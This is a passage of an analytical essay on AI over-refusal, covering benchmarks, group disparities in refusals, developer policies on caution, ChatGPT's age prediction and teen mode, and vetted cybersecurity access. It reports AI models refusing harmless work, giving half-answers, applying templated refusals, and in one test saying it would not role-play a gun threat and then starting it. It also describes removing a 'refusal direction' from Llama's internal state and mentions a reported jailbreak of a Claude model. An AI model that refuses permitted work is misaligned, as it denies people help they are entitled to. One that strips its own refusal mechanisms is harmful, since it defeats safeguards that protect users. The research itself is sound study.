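These models refuse less when the innocent reading is spelled out, even though the background was already in the audio. Like the household planners in NormAct, which followed far more norms once somebody described the scene to them, the audio models had the evidence and didn't use it. A robot that obeys the strictest plausible norms because it can't see the sign on the door needs more information, or somebody to ask, while one that can see the sign and ignores it needs better perception or reasoning.

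The comparison between models supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues also played each model the harmful-sounding speech with no background, and combined its two refusal rates into a single score. That score implies that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2-Audio each refused about 83% of the speech when it was played alone, so Gemini's extra refusals when the background was present brought no more safety on this test. However, some of Qwen2-Audio's advantage may arise simply because a weaker model could have trouble making out the words over the noise.

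Other tests go against the first prediction. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* reports that small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt invoked legal authority, and cites a 2026 study in which explicit authorisation also raised refusals of cybersecurity requests. A cautious system might reasonably ignore such claims, since anyone can type them, but that would leave its refusal rate unchanged. The likelier explanation for the increase seems to be that words such as "criminal" and "authorised" mostly appear in training next to requests that the model learned to refuse. One could also argue that the claim is itself suspicious, because people with ordinary reasons rarely bother to announce that they have permission.

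The second prediction fits the evidence less well. *EnigmaForge* (2026) is a benchmark that hides its questions in stories and also presents them in formal language. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 formal versions but accepted some of the prose ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, a filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got an answer. Filters blocked no attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Stating a puzzle formally doesn't change how dangerous it is, so a policy based on who might be asking can't explain these refusals.

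In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, whose internal state as it processes a prompt consists of lists of 4,096 numbers. They averaged these lists over harmful requests that the model refused, then subtracted the average over harmless requests that it answered, to get a "refusal direction". When they removed that direction from the model's internal state, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%.

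Over-refusal worked differently. The team gave the model harmless tasks on alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas into French. Inside the model, the harmless prompts it refused stayed close to other translation prompts. One might expect them to look like harmful prompts if the model refused because it took the worst reading as true. The direction from answered to refused harmless prompts had a similarity of only 0.41 to the general refusal direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

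Removing the general refusal direction reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but correct refusals fell by more, so the change did more harm than good. A correction fitted to each task eliminated over-refusal and left the model refusing 30% of harmful requests, still less than half its original rate.

The evidence comes from one small model, and the main analysis has just 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so some of the separation may reflect the style of the text. A critic could also say that translating instructions for making a poisonous gas isn't always harmless. Still, the model refused one task and performed another on the same text, which looks more like learned quirks than a decision about risk.

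The parallel with the strictest-norm rule therefore holds for only some over-refusals. It holds when a request really could come from someone dangerous and the model can't tell, or when a developer tells the model to be cautious. Yang and colleagues found that a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) stressing safety generally produced the most refusals, in some cases 100%. The parallel doesn't hold when a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. A model that applied the rule correctly would have answered, because it isn't plausible that someone asking that question is planning a murder.

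When a model refuses a harmless request because of its wording, the fault is in how the model applies the strictest-norm rule, so the refusal shouldn't count against the rule itself. But anyone who tells a real model to be strict will get these mistaken refusals along with the ones the rule requires, and users can't tell which kind they have received.

### Who pays for the refusals

A model may refuse harmless prompts about some groups more often than others, which an average over-refusal rate doesn't show. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. When one prompt said the writer was proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't give a response that might seem discriminatory. The refusals presumably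 came from training meant to protect such groups, but this one kept a Jewish writer from discussing their own identity with the model.

The protection is also uneven, and it doesn't go to the same people. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model in the audit. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training has focused on the most publicly prominent groups, though they couldn't check the training data.

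Over-refusal also hurts specialists, because their ordinary work resembles misuse. Biologists study pathogens, security engineers write attacks to test their own systems, and criminal lawyers ask about crimes. General benchmarks give such questions little weight, so a model can have a very low overall refusal rate and still refuse many legitimate questions from one profession.

The loss is greater when a model runs a series of steps by itself. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal in the middle of an automated research pipeline stops the whole pipeline. If a model had an independent 5% chance of refusing each harmless step, a 20-step job would finish only 36% of the time. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and the problem affects people like them, but the same calculation applies to anyone who automates a long task.

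Explaining the purpose of a request may not help either. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on five models with a sample of their questions. Changing the prompt moved refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, compared with 27 to 87 points for the three models from other developers. Nearly all of the Anthropic models' refusals on the benchmark carried the same reason code, and the researchers think they reflect a few standard templates rather than a judgment on each case. A system like that is hard to persuade, which protects against users who lie about their purpose but also obstructs biologists with legitimate requests.

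Counting only outright refusals understates how often caution makes a model less helpful. A model can also answer but leave out the useful part, or hedge so much that the answer is of little use. On the benign requests in RefusalBench, such half-answers and deflections added about 18 percentage points to the rate of plain refusals.

### What developers say about over-caution

The main developers now say that refusing isn't automatically safe. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that failing to help usually has drawbacks, even if they are sometimes worth accepting, and warns the model against citing unlikely harms or assuming bad intent. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which response would be best across all of them. It says some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm, while others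 are fine to answer even if most senders do.

This is much closer to weighing expected value than to following the strictest norm, because the answer depends on both the share of bad senders and the size of the harm. OpenAI has similarly told its models, in its published guide to model behavior, the Model Spec, to assume good intentions and to discuss any topic that isn't directly harmful.

OpenAI changed its safety training in August 2025, with GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was harmful and then either answer in full or refuse. The newer method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, trains models based on the safety of the answer instead of the request. Training penalises answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and rewards the others for being helpful. A model trained this way can withhold exact quantities for a firework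 igniter but still explain the general principle and point to safety standards.

A safe completion is a middle option, like the hospital robot's text on a screen, and such options seem to exist for many requests to language models. Jordan took 265 requests that models had refused at least some of the time, all for something directly usable such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them every time. Models could therefore have given many users an explanation instead of a flat refusal. An explanation won't satisfy someone who needs working code, though. A model trained to give partial answers may also give them where a full answer would have been fine, and a benchmark that counts only refusals would score that as an improvement.

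### The case for accepting some over-refusal

Anthropic also defends some over-caution in cybersecurity. When it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model had greater cyber capabilities, and that its filters would keep blocking some benign requests while it worked to make them more accurate. It reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5.

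Independent tests of that improvement gave conflicting results. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the refusal rate on GlobeBench fell by about half, but blocked attempts on EnigmaForge rose from 206 to 585 out of 600. A filter can evidently get less accurate on some requests even as it improves on those its developer tests.

A made-up example shows why the argument for a margin is still serious. Suppose one request in 10,000 in some field is malicious, and a filter stops 95% of those along with 5% of the harmless ones. It will block about 526 harmless requests for every malicious one it stops. By the break-even reasoning used for the robot, the filter is worthwhile if answering the average malicious request would do more than 526 times as much harm as answering a harmless one does good. Help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid would easily do that much harm, but help with an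 insulting joke would not, nor would help with most of the requests in the benchmarks.

In practice, whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what an attacker does after being blocked. If the attacker switches to another model, the filter has prevented little, and harmless users have still lost their answers. Switching may be easy, since several models in RefusalBench refused almost nothing. Defenders of the margin can reply that those models may be less capable and so less useful to an attacker. That reply is strongest for the most capable model on the market and gets weaker as others catch up.

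If the filter in the example blocked 1% of harmless requests instead of 5%, it would turn away about 105 harmless users for each attacker instead of 526, with no loss of protection. A developer may have good reason to accept the higher figure while it works on a better filter, particularly just after a jump in its models' abilities. It has much less reason to do so where a mistake would be minor, or where the filter reacts to the wording of a request rather than to what the person could do with the answer.

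## What happened when assistants applied stricter rules to users they could not identify?

A developer can also make an assistant stricter with some users, depending on who it thinks they are. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, does this with age. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025) says that ChatGPT defaults to its under-18 experience when the company isn't confident about a user's age or has incomplete information, and that adults can prove their age to leave it.

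This is the strictest-norm rule applied to two possible contexts, one with a minor and one with an adult. It is an unusually easy case because nearly everything ChatGPT may do for a minor it may also do for an adult, so the stricter norms always leave it something useful to do. They left the hospital robot nothing useful to do when the beeping might have been a patient alarm.

### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

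OpenAI began rolling out its age prediction system in January 2026. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the account's age, the times of day it is active, its usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. Predictions can change, so an account can lose the adult experience after having it for months.

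The under-18 experience reduces exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Adults misclassified as minors can regain full access by verifying their age with Persona, an outside identity-verification company.

OpenAI has since expanded the stricter rules, launching ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 with study tools and more controls for parents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that users enter this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot must not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

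On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it would also restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, starting within weeks. The limits apply even when a question seems harmless (CNA, *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*). They also cover users whom the system only predicts to be minors (Infobae, *OpenAI restringirá lo que ChatGPT responde a adolescentes sobre armas*, 2026). OpenAI is thus choosing the stricter rule both when it is unsure whether a user is a minor and when it is unsure whether a minor means harm.

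Each added restriction makes it worse for an adult to be mistaken for a minor. In January, such an adult mainly lost access to gore and role play. Now a locksmith mistaken for a minor could lose access to practical information about locks and alarms, which locksmiths need for much of their work.

### Errors in both directions

ChatGPT's age-detection system placed some adults in the teen experience. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from "more than a few" adult subscribers, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teen-related topics may trigger the misclassification. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often this happens. The rate can't be estimated from complaints alone, because they don't show how many adults the system classified correctly.

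The system also reportedly made the opposite error, at times classing about 12% of minors as adults. That figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The report also said that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, and The Decoder's summary concludes that millions of teenagers could have been affected. If the rate applied to all of those minors, the number would be about 12 million, but it may be lower because teenagers who give their real age go into the teen experience without any prediction.

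OpenAI can reduce either error by moving the classifier's threshold, but this increases the other. To illustrate, take 100 million minors and 900 million adults, which roughly matches OpenAI's claim in September of over a billion weekly users. Suppose the classifier gives each account a score for how young its user seems, the scores form a bell curve for each group, and the averages of the two curves are three standard deviations apart. That separation is invented, and the results depend on it:

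| Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults' share of the teen experience |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (12 million) | 3.4% (31 million) | 26% |
| 5% (5 million) | 8.8% (79 million) | 45% |
| 1% (1 million) | 25% (225 million) | 69% |

Going from the top row to the middle row protects 7 million more minors and restricts 48 million more adults, or about seven adults for each minor. Going from the middle row to the bottom row restricts about 37 adults for each additional minor protected. Many people would accept the first ratio, since an adult who is wrongly restricted can undo the mistake, but the second is harder to defend unless the adult experience is very dangerous for a minor.

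Better evidence would reduce both errors at once, but the classifier will often have little data on a user. CNA reports that, according to OpenAI, teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT.

### Is the default as strict as OpenAI said?

On the same figures, a user about whom ChatGPT has no information has a 10% chance of being under 18, twice the 5% threshold at which the hospital robot stopped speaking aloud. Taken literally, a policy of defaulting to the under-18 experience when information is incomplete would apply that experience to almost every new account until there was evidence that the user was an adult.

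The deployed system appears to be much more lenient. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders didn't know how well OpenAI detected teenagers who had given a false age. Their organisation, the Youth AI Safety Institute at the non-profit Common Sense Media, then tested this in a study, *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they told ChatGPT outright that they were 13.

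ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but didn't use it to decide which rules applied, and the accounts never moved to the teen experience.

A user who repeatedly says she is 13 might well be 13, so under OpenAI's stated policy that should have been enough to put her in the teen experience. OpenAI could answer that the testers were presumably adults, so a system that looks at how people use their accounts may have classified them correctly. A week may also be too short for its prediction to change. OpenAI seems to give a lot of weight to the age a user enters at sign-up, though its help page says the system can move people who gave an adult date of birth. If the system puts long-standing adult subscribers in the teen experience but not a self-declared 13-year-old, moving the threshold won't be enough to fix it.

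The Youth AI Safety Institute recommends that OpenAI treat every user as underage until they verify that they are an adult. The restrictions would then cover nearly all minors, except those who can get past the identity check, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to identify themselves or accept the same restrictions. The institute also wants known teenagers off ChatGPT until OpenAI fixes its safety problems, so under the full proposal an adult who refused the check couldn't use ChatGPT at all. Writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) offers OpenAI a choice between identifying teenagers much faster and requiring stronger age checks before giving people access.

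### Why the error rate matters for "adult mode"

The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on how much more the adult experience allows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer an "adult mode" with erotica. OpenAI planned it for December, then for the first quarter of 2026, and in March postponed it again without a new date, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the mode still had no release date in early September.

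OpenAI said it delayed adult mode because other work mattered to more users. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* listed gains in intelligence and personalisation, and added that getting the experience right would take more time. According to The Decoder, internal concerns and technical problems also contributed. The 12% figure probably played a part too, because each classifier mistake would do much more harm with adult mode on, even if mistakes were no more frequent than before.

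During the delay, ChatGPT has applied the stricter rule on erotica to everyone, including adults who have already proved their age. OpenAI could have opened adult mode only to those adults, which would have made errors in age prediction largely irrelevant. But Keegan reports in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* that the company's council of mental health experts unanimously opposed the plan. One of their concerns was unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, which an identity check does not prevent.

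### What it costs to appeal

An identity check resolves almost all doubt about a user's age, so ChatGPT can then drop its strict default. But the user has to hand over personal information to correct someone else's mistake.

Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. OpenAI does receive a date of birth or an estimated age. When the system launched, TechRadar reported that OpenAI said Persona would pass back only a yes or no, so the company now seems to collect more than it first suggested.

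A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. People who discuss private matters with ChatGPT have especially good reasons both to want the adult rules and to avoid attaching their face or passport to the account. Those who refuse stay under the teen rules, so the remaining errors will disproportionately affect people who value their privacy.

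The age predictions also reduce every user's privacy. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* objects that the system gathers ever more data about how people use the chatbot, and that OpenAI avoids plain terms such as "biometrics" for the selfie check. An adult who doesn't want OpenAI to analyse their habits can stop the predictions by verifying their age, but verification also requires giving up some privacy.

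Not every user can verify their age to get out of the stricter rules. Users whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult experience can verify at any time, but OpenAI says availability varies in other situations. This gap deserves more attention than the occasional wrong guess about age, because a strict default is much easier to justify if everyone can get out of it.

### Do the stricter rules protect the people who get them?

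The same October 2026 assessment also tested how well the teen experience works once it is on. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it, mostly from accounts registered to teenagers. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the Youth AI Safety Institute found:

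| What ChatGPT's response did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The new teen experience was better at sending people to a trusted adult but worse on every other measure in the table. On prompts about depression, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%.

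ChatGPT did far better at withholding content. It refused all the romantic and sexual role play that testers explicitly asked for, and generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It was less reliable with violence. In one case it said it wouldn't role-play someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. Overall, the teen experience mostly followed its rules about what not to do, but often neglected its rules about what it should do. Stricter rules usually just limit what a system can do, which does little to help a 13-year-old who needs someone to notice that she is in danger.

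ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, virtually all its responses to the 201 crisis prompts contained at least one, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger. Only 13% did afterwards, so it lost an easy way to find out how serious a situation was. At the same time, it offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for them, so it was overcautious with these users while being careless with users in crisis.

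Alerts to parents worked badly too. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, but some test accounts had been linked for longer.

The comparison has several weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new settings might not have caused the decline. The Youth AI Safety Institute didn't measure how well its raters agreed with each other, and it discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that its funders include makers of some of the products it tests. The accounts in the table belonged to supposed teenagers both before and after the launch, so the figures compare older protections with newer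 ones. To judge the default, one would need to know how a teenager in crisis would have fared in the adult experience, which the figures don't show.

The failures still weaken the case for restricting adults to protect minors. Restricting seven adults for each extra minor may be justified if the protection is effective, but is harder to justify if it often fails. Parents who know the teen experience is on may also watch less closely.

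### Cybersecurity tools for vetted users

No quick check can show whether a security researcher is honest in the way a selfie can show roughly how old someone is. A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from an engineer who will repair them or a criminal who will exploit them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept strict cybersecurity safeguards for the general public and looser ones for users they had vetted.

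Anthropic applied stricter rules to users it could not identify by releasing two versions of one model. Keegan reports that in June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and restricted Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Anthropic had warned in May that Mythos had quickly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software.

Under this arrangement, everyone gets the strict rules until Anthropic has a reason to trust them. ChatGPT, by contrast, seems to treat most people who say they are adults as adults unless there are signs that they aren't. Anthropic's stricter approach makes sense if one attacker could do enormous damage. It also avoids predicting people's character from their habits, because only those who want the looser rules have to identify themselves. But it leaves out legitimate users Anthropic has no reason to know, such as students, freelance testers and volunteers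 who maintain small open-source projects. They have to use the public model, whose filters also block some harmless requests.

The harm prevented by the restriction is difficult to estimate because nobody can count the attacks that a withheld model would have made possible. There is some evidence that the public version's safeguards wouldn't have been enough on their own. Days after the release, the US government told Anthropic that it had evidence of a possible jailbreak, or way around those safeguards. According to Keegan, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon researchers had used particular prompts to evade some of Fable 5's restrictions. Anthropic played down the problem and said the technique could also affect other companies' models.

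The government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. American security engineers lost access, and so did the trusted partners Anthropic had already vetted.
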